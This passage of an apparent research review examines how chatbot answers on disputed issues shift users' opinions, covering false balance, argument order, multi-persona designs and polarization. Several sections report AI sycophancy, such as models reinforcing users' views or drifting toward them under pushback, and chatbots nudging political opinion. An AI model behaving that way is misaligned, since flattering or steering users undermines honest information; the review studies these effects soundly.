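Extra advocates did not help, although about 80% of viewers in the second experiment could recall exactly how many there had been. They did not help in the third experiment either, where every guest spoke. The most likely explanation is that viewers didn't treat a television panel as a sample of scientific opinion, and they had little reason to, since producers choose the guests. A chatbot that wrote five paragraphs for the majority and one for the minority might have the same problem. Stating how opinion is split and explaining why the minority is probably wrong looks more promising.

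The evidence on warnings conflicts. Schmid and colleagues found that a warning helped on most measures, whether or not an advocate also rebutted the denier. Han and colleagues found that a warning about fake debates had minimal effect. Han's participants already tended to believe that body language gives liars away, while Schmid's were asked about a vaccine for an invented disease, so they could not have had a settled opinion about it. Han's team also measured perceived consensus and policy support, while Schmid's measured views of the vaccine itself. For a chatbot, fixing the layout of its own answer is simpler than warning readers about it.

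### Whether models retreat when users doubt the science

Even a model that normally weighs the evidence well might stop doing so under pressure from a user. Language models can be sycophantic, meaning they adjust their answers towards what a user seems to want to hear. If someone writes, "I think climate change is overblown, but what does the science say?", a sycophantic model might treat settled science as one opinion among several.

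*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and collected 135,000 responses. Each question came in a neutral version and in versions where the user expressed concern, mild scepticism or strong scepticism.

The models mostly did not weaken their claims when users were sceptical. On climate questions, strong scepticism roughly tripled Llama's use of language asserting the consensus, while its use of false-balance language stayed about the same. Qwen also asserted the consensus somewhat more, though in a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed. An independent judge's comparison of paired Llama replies supported the phrase counts, with the reply to the sceptical user judged more assertive in 63.6% of pairs.

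However, Llama rebutted a myth about vaccines slightly less firmly when a sceptical user repeated it than when a neutral user did. Longer conversations also revealed problems that did not appear with single questions. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, Llama became less firm about established facts but firmer in correcting myths, so its average assertiveness hardly changed. Qwen's assertiveness fell the most overall.

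Cheon also used a simple classifier to detect from the models' internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. It was 100% accurate for Llama and Qwen, but at most 72% accurate for Mistral. Mistral may therefore have seemed steady because it did not represent the user's doubt clearly, and that steadiness might not last. Its behaviour did change in the five-turn test, but by becoming more assertive.

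These results are reassuring about one failure, but the models are much smaller and older than the leading chatbots of late 2026, and the study didn't test the replies on readers. A model can use assertive language and still give a fringe view half the answer, and a reply that asserts the consensus more strongly could annoy a sceptic. To find out whether the behaviour helps, researchers would need to ask sceptical users what share of scientists they think agree, before and after they read the reply.

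### Which view comes first

A primacy effect occurs when the information people read first influences them most, and a recency effect occurs when the information they read last does. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people formed a better impression of someone whose description began with "intelligent" and ended with "mean" than of someone described in the reverse order. Later researchers also found recency effects, so they had to work out how to predict which effect would occur.

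In an influential 1992 model, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed that an argument has more effect when the reader's current view is further from the position it supports. Suppose a resident's support for the lower limit starts at 50 out of 100. Each argument for the limit moves that support 40% of the way towards 100, and each argument against it moves it 40% of the way towards 0.

- Case for 20 mph first: support rises from 50 to 70, and the case against then lowers it by 40% of 70, to 42.
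- Case against first: support falls from 50 to 30, and the case for then raises it by 40% of the remaining 70 points, to 58.

The resident's final view differs by 16 points depending on which of the two arguments comes first, and in both orders the last argument has more influence. The model predicts this when people update their view after each argument. If they read everything before making up their minds, it predicts that the first argument will tend to have more influence.

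Whether an argument is positive or negative may matter as well as its position. *Dwelling on the Bad* (Burns, Pothos and White, 2025) reanalysed three earlier studies and reported two new experiments. In all five, negative items affected people's responses to later positive items more than positive items affected their responses to later negative ones. If this applies to policy arguments, putting the complaint about longer journeys first could weaken the case for safety more than putting safety first would weaken the complaint.

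*Two-sided messages in GM food news* reports that people who read about the risks of genetically modified food and then its benefits were angrier than people who read an unrelated article. But the unrelated article didn't mention the food's risks, so this comparison can't show that the order caused the anger.

In Koehler's study of economists, neither the order of the comments nor the position of the percentages changed how much agreement people perceived. But people were more willing to base policy on the economists' view when the supporting comment came first (3.25 on a five-point scale, against 2.87). The opposite order may work better for correcting falsehoods. *The Effects of Message Order and Debiasing Information in Misinformation Correction* (Dai, Yu and Shen, 2021) found that a correction worked best when it came after the misinformation and was accompanied by a message about avoiding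 bias.

### Acknowledging the reader's side

A message that tries to change someone's mind can acknowledge that person's existing view at the start or at the end. In 2024, Xu and Petty reported that two-sided messages had a larger advantage over one-sided ones in making people open to the other side when the acknowledgement came at the end.

They measured openness, which their earlier experiments had shown can rise without any change of attitude. The wording may also explain part of the result. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) points out that, before acknowledging the reader's view, one of their messages said it would explain why face masks are important. Readers who opposed masks therefore knew that an argument for them was coming, which could have spoiled the effect of the acknowledgement.

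The 2026 paper reports three experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. Participants read one text describing individual studies that seemed to show homeopathy working, and another giving the scientific consensus that, across all the evidence, it works no better than a placebo. After each text, participants in the first two experiments rated how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy. The third experiment also included groups who did not rate it.

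The table shows how much more often people said afterwards that homeopathy doesn't work when they read the favourable studies first than when they read the consensus first.

| Experiment | Rated trust between the texts? | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | +16 |
| Second | Yes | +15 |
| Third | Yes | +18 |
| Third | No | −3 (not significant) |

Order mattered only when people had to rate the research midway. In the first experiment, those who had just read the favourable studies rated the research as more trustworthy (5.35 out of 7) than those who had just read the consensus (4.81). The paper's explanation is that people try to be consistent, so those who had said they trusted the research found it awkward to dismiss it when it went against their views. People who saw the consensus first could call the research untrustworthy from the start.

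Hogarth and Einhorn's model offers another explanation. A question between the texts encourages people to update their beliefs step by step, which favours whichever text comes last. Under either explanation, the result may reflect what people were willing to report more than what they believed. For example, someone who wants to look consistent may tick "not effective" but keep buying the pills.

In the third experiment, presenting the consensus alone changed the most answers. Every two-sided version did significantly worse than the consensus alone on at least one measure, except the one that put the favourable studies first and asked about trust in between. That version didn't do better than it, and the experiment can't show that the two were equally good. These results fit the earlier finding that raising an objection without rebutting it makes a message slightly less persuasive, since the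 text on the consensus put the favourable studies in context but didn't explain what was wrong with them.

An AI should not necessarily leave such studies out. A homeopathy supporter who has heard of them may suspect the AI of hiding them, and one who hasn't will probably hear of them later. But the AI should explain why a few studies can show a benefit even if the treatment has none. For example, if researchers run 100 fair trials of a useless remedy and use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five will meet it by chance.

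The homeopathy experiments also suggest that order may matter more in a conversation than in a single answer. A resident who reads both sides of the speed-limit question together may be little affected by their order. In a chat, the resident may read the case for 20 mph, reply "that's convincing", and only then ask for the other side. That reply is a small public commitment, much like the trust rating. Developers who find no order effect with single answers should therefore test conversations separately. If there is an effect, randomizing the order would stop the chatbot from swaying all its users in the same direction, but each user would still see one side first.

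### One narrator or several personas

Most chatbots present disagreement through a single narrator, who might write, "Parents often want slower traffic, while some commuters object to the delay." A multi-persona interface would let a parent, a commuter and a traffic engineer each speak in the first person, though the same model usually writes all of them. In the 1953 experiment by Jarrett and Sherriffs, an impartial account made male students more moderate, while a debate pushed them further towards their own side. The choice of voice could therefore matter even when the arguments don't change.

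Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, provide early evidence on the effect of the number of AI voices. They randomly assigned 94 people to discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The agents argued against the participant's view on one issue and for it on the other. The groups differed only in how many agents presented the same content.

People who talked to several agents changed their opinions more than people who talked to one. They moved towards the agents' position when the agents disagreed with them, and became more extreme when the agents agreed. They also felt more social pressure, and some described wanting to belong to the group. Younger participants were more susceptible. Five agents did not shift opinions more than three did, and more people in the five-agent group rejected the arguments and moved the other way.

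With only about 31 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between groups, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more. It therefore provides little evidence on whether three agents are as influential as five. All the agents in a conversation also took the same side, unlike the voices in a multi-perspective answer, so the experiment doesn't show how AI voices that disagree would influence users.

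People may treat each persona's agreement as separate evidence because that habit works well with other people. If five engineers independently examine a junction and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is strong evidence. If each engineer's opinion doubles the odds that the conclusion is right, five independent opinions raise even odds to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. Five personas that repeat one model's opinion should count only once, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. A reader who treats the personas as independent will be far too confident, even if everything the personas say about the junction is true.

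In Schmid and colleagues' third experiment, dividing the advocates' arguments among five speakers instead of three did not make the audience more favourable to the vaccine. This seems to conflict with Song's result, but Schmid's participants only watched a discussion, while Song's took part in one. Pressure to conform may depend on feeling that the group is talking to you.

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of earlier research, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue for multi-persona interfaces because they think a single authoritative voice discourages users from comparing ideas, narrows their political views and hides cultural differences. Their mock-up shows a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher side by side, with controls for the number of personas and how much they differ. No persona gives a finished answer, so the user has to weigh what each one says.

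The case for these benefits is still mostly theoretical. Some studies in the review tested chatbots that ask probing questions in a single voice, and one tested whether AI agents produce more original ideas when they talk to one another. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Song's experiment to support showing users distinct perspectives, although its agents all took the same stance. They acknowledge that researchers know very little about how people use such interfaces over time, and call for direct comparisons with ordinary chatbots.

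They are clearer about the risks. If the personas are too alike, they may pressure users to conform, as Song's agents did, and a designer could use personas that only seem varied to steer people towards one conclusion. Reading several voices also takes more effort, and users may learn to ignore a Skeptic who objects to everything. The review separately notes that a chatbot's assigned persona can drift noticeably within about eight turns. Personas that really disagree at first could therefore sound more and more alike in a long conversation, by which time the user has come to see them as separate people.

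Personas can also create false balance. If the Skeptic disputes that slower cars injure fewer people, one voice in four represents a view that only three researchers in 100 hold in the earlier example. A narrator can mention that view in a clause, but a persona needs a turn to speak. Even the Fact Checker may not solve this, because its correction appears as one more opinion from the panel. The format works better for questions of value, where a parent and a commuter can explain what matters to them without either being wrong. The chatbot could state the injury figures once, in its own voice, before the personas discuss what to do about them.

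Another design in the review requires users to commit to a position before they see the AI's counterarguments, which may well encourage independent thought. But in the homeopathy experiments, giving an answer midway changed how people responded to what they read next, so a user who has just written "keep it at 30" may find it harder to accept a good argument for 20.

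## Attitude change after AI answers

Most experiments so far have tested messages written by people, or AI messages that argued for one side. A few trials from 2025 and 2026 are closer to ordinary use, where someone asks a chatbot about a disputed issue and gets a balanced or apparently neutral answer. Readers' views sometimes shifted slightly on average, usually in the direction the AI's text leaned, but these trials provide much less evidence about why.

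### Opposing, reinforcing and balanced chatbots

The most direct comparison is in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 83 students each talked with one of three chatbots about whether economic growth helps protect the environment. All three were built on the older model GPT-3.5. Each student gave an opinion and a reason for it. The balanced chatbot then offered one argument for the student's view and one against. The opposing chatbot disagreed with the student and the reinforcing chatbot agreed, each explaining why. After five to ten rounds, the students gave their opinion again.

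The researchers sorted opinions into "for", "against" and "no clear stance", and counted any move between these categories as a change. Afterwards, each student discussed the topic by text with another person and then rated how much they trusted the chatbot.

| Chatbot | Students | Changed opinion | Later discussion rounds in which students expressed agreement | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
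| Balanced | 29 | 31% | 39% | 5.49 |
| Opposing | 27 | 59% | 31% | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 33% | 49% | 5.17 |

The opposing chatbot changed the most opinions, but only its lead over the balanced one was statistically significant, and even that result is shaky. The p-value is about .03, and the researchers did not adjust for making three comparisons, although they made that adjustment elsewhere in the paper. The difference would not be significant at the stricter threshold they used there (.0167). Their summary table also lists a significant lead for the opposing chatbot over the reinforcing one, but their own test of that difference was not significant.

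The sample is too small to estimate the effects precisely. The gap between the opposing and balanced chatbots was 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 53. The results for the balanced and reinforcing chatbots were almost identical, at 31% and 33%, but the true difference between them could easily be 20 points in either direction.

Oddly, a third of the students changed their opinion even after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. Some had probably never been sure and just answered differently the second time. Song and colleagues had no group that skipped the chatbot, so nobody can tell how many of the nine students who changed their minds after the balanced conversation would have done so anyway. They also counted a student who went from "agree" to "not sure" the same as one who switched sides.

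In the later discussion, each student talked with a research assistant who disagreed from a script and then gradually moved towards consensus. Students who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement more often than those who had used the opposing one. The balanced group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The statistical test treated all 502 rounds of discussion as independent, although each student contributed about six, so it probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Because every discussion had to end in agreement, the experiment can't show whether a balanced conversation makes agreement easier to reach.

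The trust ratings are the firmest result. Students trusted the opposing chatbot less than either of the others, and rated it more than one standard deviation below the balanced chatbot, a difference large enough to detect even in this sample. Trust in the balanced and reinforcing chatbots did not differ significantly. Part of the distrust may come from the study's design, because the opposing chatbot had to switch sides whenever the student did, and two students complained that it kept changing its opinion.

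A larger experiment gives less reason to think that arguing with a chatbot changes many minds. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave 266 Americans an opposing case on one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read it as a fixed text, some debated it with GPT-4o, and some debated it with a version of GPT-4o that knew their background. Opinions moved by an average of 0.75, 0.87 and 0.93 points respectively on a five-point scale, and chance could easily produce the differences between the groups. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include people whose opinions drifted for no reason.

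The chatbots' positions shifted more than the participants' did. GPT-4o started firmly opposed to each participant's position and ended 1.2 points closer to it on average, or 1.5 points when it had information about the person's background. A chatbot that starts with a balanced answer might also shift toward the user's view, so a user who keeps pushing for one side could end up with a one-sided conversation.

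### A spoken conversation with no assigned stance

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI is not told which side to take. The researchers asked 616 UK adults, before and after the task, whether feminism has not gone far enough (0) or has gone too far (10). Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the AI to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough in one group and that it had gone too far in another, and gave it no stance in the third. A control group instead recorded a short audio clip of their own views.

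Compared with the control group, the "not far enough" conversations moved opinion by −0.96 points and the "too far" conversations by +0.38. The conversations with no assigned stance moved it by −0.37 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.6 to −0.1), towards "not far enough". This effect is small, about 4% of the scale, but it is about as large as the effect when the AI was instructed to defend the "too far" view.

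The researchers asked the AI to keep the conversation going with short replies but did not ask it to set out both sides, so this was not quite a test of a balanced answer. A second AI model, whose judgements they had checked against human ones, classed 98% of the conversations without a stance as sycophantic, meaning that GPT-4o reinforced the user's opinion or softened any challenge until it was barely a challenge. Opinion still moved in one direction on average, which indiscriminate flattery would not produce.

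One possible explanation is that GPT-4o made a better case for "not far enough" than for "too far". In the transcripts, when it defended "not far enough", it brought in new evidence in 98% of conversations and engaged with the reasons of 83% of the users who disagreed. When it defended "too far", it used evidence in 88% of conversations and engaged with the reasons of only 24% of those who disagreed, often changing the subject. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that its training left it leaning toward "not far enough", but they add that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far".

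They found no association between sycophancy and opinion change. This is weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade, because nearly every conversation was sycophantic, which left few others for comparison. Comparisons like this also have a more general problem. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment shows the effect of being assigned to a type of conversation, not the effect of what the AI happened to say in it. If researchers assign a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot, the two will have very different conversations, and whatever makes them talk differently may also affect how easily they change their minds.

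The control group also spent much less time on the subject, so some of the shift could come from ten minutes of thinking about feminism. Some could also come from participants' reluctance to tell researchers that feminism has gone too far. The experiment covered one question and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

### Summaries of little-known history

People often ask chatbots for background rather than opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans accurate summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, which wrote a default version, one with a liberal slant and one with a conservative slant. Readers then answered questions about related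 current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summary had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal one, although GPT-4o was instructed only to write it as a historian and teacher. Emphasis alone could explain this. For example, an accurate history of a town's speed limits could open with a child's death at a crossing or with a shopkeepers' protest.

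The default result is fragile, though. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant difference between the default summary and Wikipedia in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no difference. The experiment also can't show whether GPT-4o made readers more liberal or Wikipedia made them more conservative, because the researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand and every group read a summary.

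The choice of events probably contributed to the effect too. In an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Daniel Karell said he had half expected to find no effect, and that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably not have produced one because people already have firm views about them. He called the effects modest and said they might accumulate over repeated chatbot use, which nobody has tested. If he is right about familiarity, a default answer should influence people's views on an obscure planning dispute more than their views on abortion.

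### Search summaries and podcasts

Many people now see AI answers at the top of a search page without opening a chatbot. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people a mock results page on one of four debated health issues. The page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, an AI summary that stressed harms, or no summary (the control). The table gives the effect (d) of each type of summary compared with no summary.

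| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Taken together, the summaries shifted all three outcomes towards their own stance. The summaries of benefits had a clear effect only on attitudes, but Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness on any outcome when they compared these summaries directly with the warnings.

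Where the summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. Moving it from the middle to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. The summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the issue and on people who trusted AI more.

Xu and colleagues tested short summaries that openly take a side, not balanced ones, but their results still help in judging how much a short summary can shift attitudes. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations is about 6 points. A summary that covers both sides and leans only slightly would presumably have a smaller effect.

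In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 Americans a page of search results with a short AI overview, and an AI-made podcast on the same topic, in either order. The topics ranged from whether obesity is a disease to whether abortion should be legal. For each participant, both sources supported the statement on their topic, both opposed it, or, in the neutral version, both mixed the two sides. The researchers measured attitudes before, between and after the two sources.

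By the end, 41% of participants had the same attitude as at the start, 25% held theirs more strongly, 17% held theirs less strongly and 17% had switched sides. Every participant received the material, so without a comparison group these figures don't show how many people changed their attitude because of it.

One-sided material had a clearly different effect from neutral material in only two of eight comparisons. A supportive podcast heard first raised support by 0.64 points more than a neutral one, and an opposing podcast heard second lowered it by 0.51 points more. The other six comparisons showed no significant difference, and with eight tests an occasional false positive is likely. The safest reading is that one-sided material sometimes moves people about half a point further on this scale than mixed material does.

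Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of source order on how much people's attitudes changed. Similar shares of people switched sides, 18% with the podcast first and 15% with the search results first. They also report that people changed their attitudes more when the podcast came first, but they base this on a difference in attitudes that existed before anyone had read or heard either source, so the order can't have caused it.

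### Knowledge and certainty

People can learn a lot from an answer without changing their position. *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 194 people used either a chatbot or a search engine to research a debated question, such as whether schools should require uniforms. Before and after the research, they listed the arguments they knew for and against.

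Chatbot users added an average of 2.8 new arguments and search users 2.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of each group ended with the attitude they started with. Certainty was also the same in both groups, at 4.4 out of 5, but the researchers measured it only at the end, so they can't say whether it rose or fell. Chatbot users spent about eight minutes on the task, compared with five and a half for search users.

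The count of new arguments is probably too high. Most people didn't repeat the arguments from their first list, so the second list may include points they already knew but hadn't thought to write down the first time. A group that did no research would have shown how many "new" arguments people produce just by being asked twice.

Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a voting-advice chatbot mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better, with a median of 5 out of 7. But people who used chatbots every day were more than twice as likely to report a larger gain as those who rarely or never did, which could reflect enthusiasm for chatbots as much as learning. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) uses a better approach, testing users' knowledge of an issue and asking how confident they are, both before and after the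 conversation. This can show whether users learned something or only became more confident.

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether hearing both sides makes people more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether a market for supersonic aircraft ever existed. Some people read a debate in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one. Others questioned a single copy that defended one of the two statements.

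Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among those who read the debate and fell from 51% to 49% among those who heard one side from a single AI. This is encouraging because people could often tell the truth from the falsehood even though a debate gives both equal space. But the single AI defended the false statement in half of the material, so people who believed it would have been right about half the time. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to that level. With about 100 people per condition, the 9-point gap between the groups afterwards could easily be luck.

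People who were confident after reading a debate were right more often than readers overall. Of everyone who read a debate, including some who then discussed it in a group, 61% chose the true statement, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. An answer that raises certainty is less worrying if the people who become certain are mostly right, though researchers can check this only on factual questions.

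All these experiments measured effects within a single session, so they can't show whether a balanced answer still matters weeks later. The effects of inoculation faded within a month, which is a reason to doubt that it does. None of the experiments compared an explicitly balanced answer with both a one-sided answer and no answer. The voice study came closest, but its AI wasn't instructed to be balanced and its control group didn't talk to an AI. A better control is an equally long conversation about an unrelated topic, such as the travel chats in *DeliberationBench* (2026).

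### Three ways the average can move

If average support for a 20 mph limit rises by 2 points out of 100 after residents read a balanced answer, at least three things could have happened.

- New information: some residents didn't know how far the lower limit would cut serious injuries, and became more supportive when they found out.
- Uneven arguments: the AI gave each side a paragraph, but backed the case for 20 with figures and reduced the case for 30 to a vague complaint about delays.
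- Movement towards the middle: residents with strong views became more moderate. If the town has more strong opponents than strong supporters, this raises the average.

Regression to the mean can easily pass for movement towards the middle. A resident who has just been stuck in traffic may rate the lower limit at 20, and at 24 on a calmer day. People with extreme scores are more likely than others to have been caught at an unusual moment, so as a group they tend to score closer to the average the second time, even if they read nothing in between:

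Expected second score = group average + r × (first score − group average)

Here r is the correlation between two measurements of the same people when nothing has happened to change their views.

Suppose researchers randomly assign 600 residents to read the answer and 600 to read a recipe. Each group has 300 opponents who start at 20, 200 undecided residents at 50 and 100 supporters at 80, so the average is 40. If r is 0.9, opponents who read the recipe should score 40 + 0.9 × (20 − 40), or 22, the second time. The last two columns show the results if the answer raised the average by 2 points in different ways.

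| Residents | First score | Second score: recipe | Second score: new information or uneven arguments | Second score: movement towards the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 20 | 22 | 24 | 28 |
| Undecided | 50 | 49 | 51 | 49 |
| Supporters | 80 | 76 | 78 | 70 |
| Everyone | 40 | 40 | 42 | 42 |

In the column for new information or uneven arguments, supporters who read the answer fell from 80 to 78, while those who read the recipe fell to 76, so the answer raised their support by 2 points, the same as everyone else's. Without the recipe group, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the answer had lowered their support. If the answer had moved people towards the middle, opponents would end up 6 points above the opponents who read the recipe, and supporters would end up 6 points below the supporters who read it.

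New information and uneven arguments produce the same scores in this example, so the researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. They could test beforehand what residents know about injuries and journey times. If a third of each group didn't know the injury figures, and only those residents moved, by 6 points each, new information is the likely cause. If residents who already knew the figures moved just as much, the way the AI argued is a better explanation. To check, the researchers could randomly assign some residents a version with the same facts and an equally well-made case for 30. If the shift disappears, uneven arguments caused it. Uneven arguments are not always a fault in the original answer, because sometimes one side has better evidence.

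Measuring people's attitudes before they read makes small shifts much easier to detect. With the numbers above, the researchers would need about 2,000 residents per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect using only the scores after reading, but about 370 if they adjusted for the scores before. A more reliable scale also helps. In the persuasion trials in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants answered three questions about each issue, both before and after, so one careless answer affected their score less.

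In the voice study, regression to the mean can't explain the shift, because it would have affected the control group as well. In the conversations without a stance, people moved an extra 0.12 points for every point closer to "too far" they began on the scale. This looks like a general shift combined with some movement towards the middle, although people who already thought that feminism had not gone far enough had little room to move further. Wise and colleagues read their participants' conversations with persuasive chatbots and got the opposite impression. Moderates seemed easier to convince, and people with more extreme views sometimes resisted, which would limit any movement towards the middle.

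New information alone is a poor explanation for the attitude change in the history experiment, since participants who read Wikipedia learned about the same unfamiliar events. Differences in what each text included and emphasized are a more likely cause. New information better explains the effect of the search summaries, at least those that stressed benefits, because they had more effect on people who knew little about the issue. The students in Song and colleagues' study could have changed their attitudes for any of these reasons, or just given a different answer the second time.

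## Polarization after AI conversations

A conversation with a chatbot can change people's views without bringing them closer together. In a large trial of ordinary political conversations with chatbots, Democrats and Republicans stayed about as far apart as before. Researchers have narrowed disagreements a little with chatbots that argue against the user or steer the user towards the middle, but those chatbots are doing something quite different from giving a balanced answer.

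### Four measures that can disagree

Researchers measure polarization in at least four ways. The first three use people's positions on an issue, and the fourth uses their feelings.

- Spread: the standard deviation of everyone's scores, whichever side they are on.
- Gap: the difference between two groups' averages, such as those of Democrats and Republicans.
- Extremity: how far people are, on average, from the midpoint of the scale.
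- Affective polarization: warmth towards one's own side minus warmth towards the other, usually on scales from 0 to 100.

Suppose two opponents of the 20 mph limit rate their support at 2 and 4 out of 10, and two supporters rate theirs at 6 and 8. The groups average 3 and 7, so the gap is 4. The scores lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from their overall average of 5, so the standard deviation is √((9 + 1 + 1 + 9) ÷ 4), or about 2.2. The midpoint of the scale is also 5, so extremity is (3 + 1 + 1 + 3) ÷ 4, or 2. The table shows how three changes affect these figures.

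| | Opponents | Supporters | Gap | Spread | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 4 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Everyone moves up by one | 3, 5 | 7, 9 | 4 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Each group splits | 1, 5 | 5, 9 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Everyone ends up in favour | 7, 8 | 8, 9 | 1 | 0.7 | 3 |

Parallel updating, where everyone moves up by one point, changes none of the measures. When each group splits, only the spread rises. In the last row, the residents nearly agree, but they count as more extreme because their positions are near the end of the scale. A researcher who measured only extremity would report that polarization had increased.

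Affective polarization can change while positions stay the same. Someone who rates their own side at 80 and the other at 30 has a polarization score of 50. The score falls to 40 if they rate the other side 10 points higher, but also if they rate their own side 10 points lower.

### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* compares how chatbots and deliberative polls affect people's opinions. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree. The organizers then survey them again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider the issue properly.

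The researchers took 65 policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbot design from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, and the rest talked to it about travel. In the policy conversations, the chatbot's only standing instruction was to hide its name and maker, so people saw something close to its default behaviour. These conversations lasted 10 minutes on average.

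About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for general political questions and 1.30 points for questions about chatbots, counting movement in either direction. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = .02 and .01), and the travel group showed no sign of it. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants enjoyed talking to some more than others.

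The spread of opinion rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican barely changed (+0.03), but it had narrowed by 0.31 in the polls.

The rise in spread is weak evidence that the conversations drove people apart. It was larger than chance would easily produce, but not significantly larger than the change in the travel group (p = .07). The researchers also had not planned the comparison of party gaps in advance. The safer conclusion is that talking to a chatbot did not produce the convergence that the polls did.

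Even if the increase is real, it need not mean that people hardened their views. Suppose the scores start with a standard deviation of 3, and each conversation pushes its user up or down by an amount unrelated to their starting view. If those pushes have a standard deviation of 0.8, then:

New spread = √(old spread² + spread of the pushes²) = √(3² + 0.8²) ≈ 3.1

The spread of opinion rises by 0.1, although nobody is more likely to move towards their own side than away from it. The party gap stays the same because shifts in opposite directions cancel out within each party. The published averages fit this pattern but can't show that it happened.

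### What a private conversation lacks

The researchers suggest that chatbots may flatter users more than human opponents do, but they did not test this.

Another possible reason is that people in a deliberative poll read the same briefing and hear the same experts, which gives them some reason to move in the same direction. They also meet opponents who raise objections they would never have thought to ask about. In a private chat, the user's messages largely determine what comes up. The suggested opening message in *DeliberationBench* asked the chatbot to help the user "explore my own views", which invites a conversation about what the user already thinks.

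For example, a driver who opposes the 20 mph limit might ask a chatbot about journey times and fuel use, get accurate answers and never hear about injuries. In a small group, a parent would probably mention injuries within minutes. But the driver might also soften his answer because he likes the parent or wants to avoid a quarrel. Some of the convergence in a group could come from social pressure rather than better information.

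### Whether resemblance to deliberation shows good influence

*DeliberationBench* also argues that if a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll, there is some reason to think its influence is good. This standard is appealing because people can accept it without agreeing on which way an AI should move opinion on taxes or voting, as long as they agree that deliberation is a fair way to change one's mind.

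A deliberative poll is fair because of its process, but the benchmark compares outcomes. Suppose a poll raises average support for the 20 mph limit from 50 to 56 out of 100. One chatbot also raises support to 56 by explaining the injury figures accurately, and another does so by doubling them. Both match the poll, but only the first gave people accurate information. The researchers acknowledge that chatbots may influence people by different means, and they advise against training models to match the polls. Participants rated how accurate the replies seemed, but those ratings wouldn't identify false claims that participants believed.

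The correlation could also arise because any serious discussion makes people notice the costs of popular proposals and the benefits of unpopular ones. Chatbots and polls would then move opinion in similar directions even if people learned different things from them. The travel group rules out the possibility that people shift this way just from being asked twice, but it can't rule out a general effect of discussing the subject.

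The polls are also an imperfect standard. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and the facts can change after the poll. The researchers left out immigration for this reason. A chatbot with newer evidence might be right to move opinion in the opposite direction.

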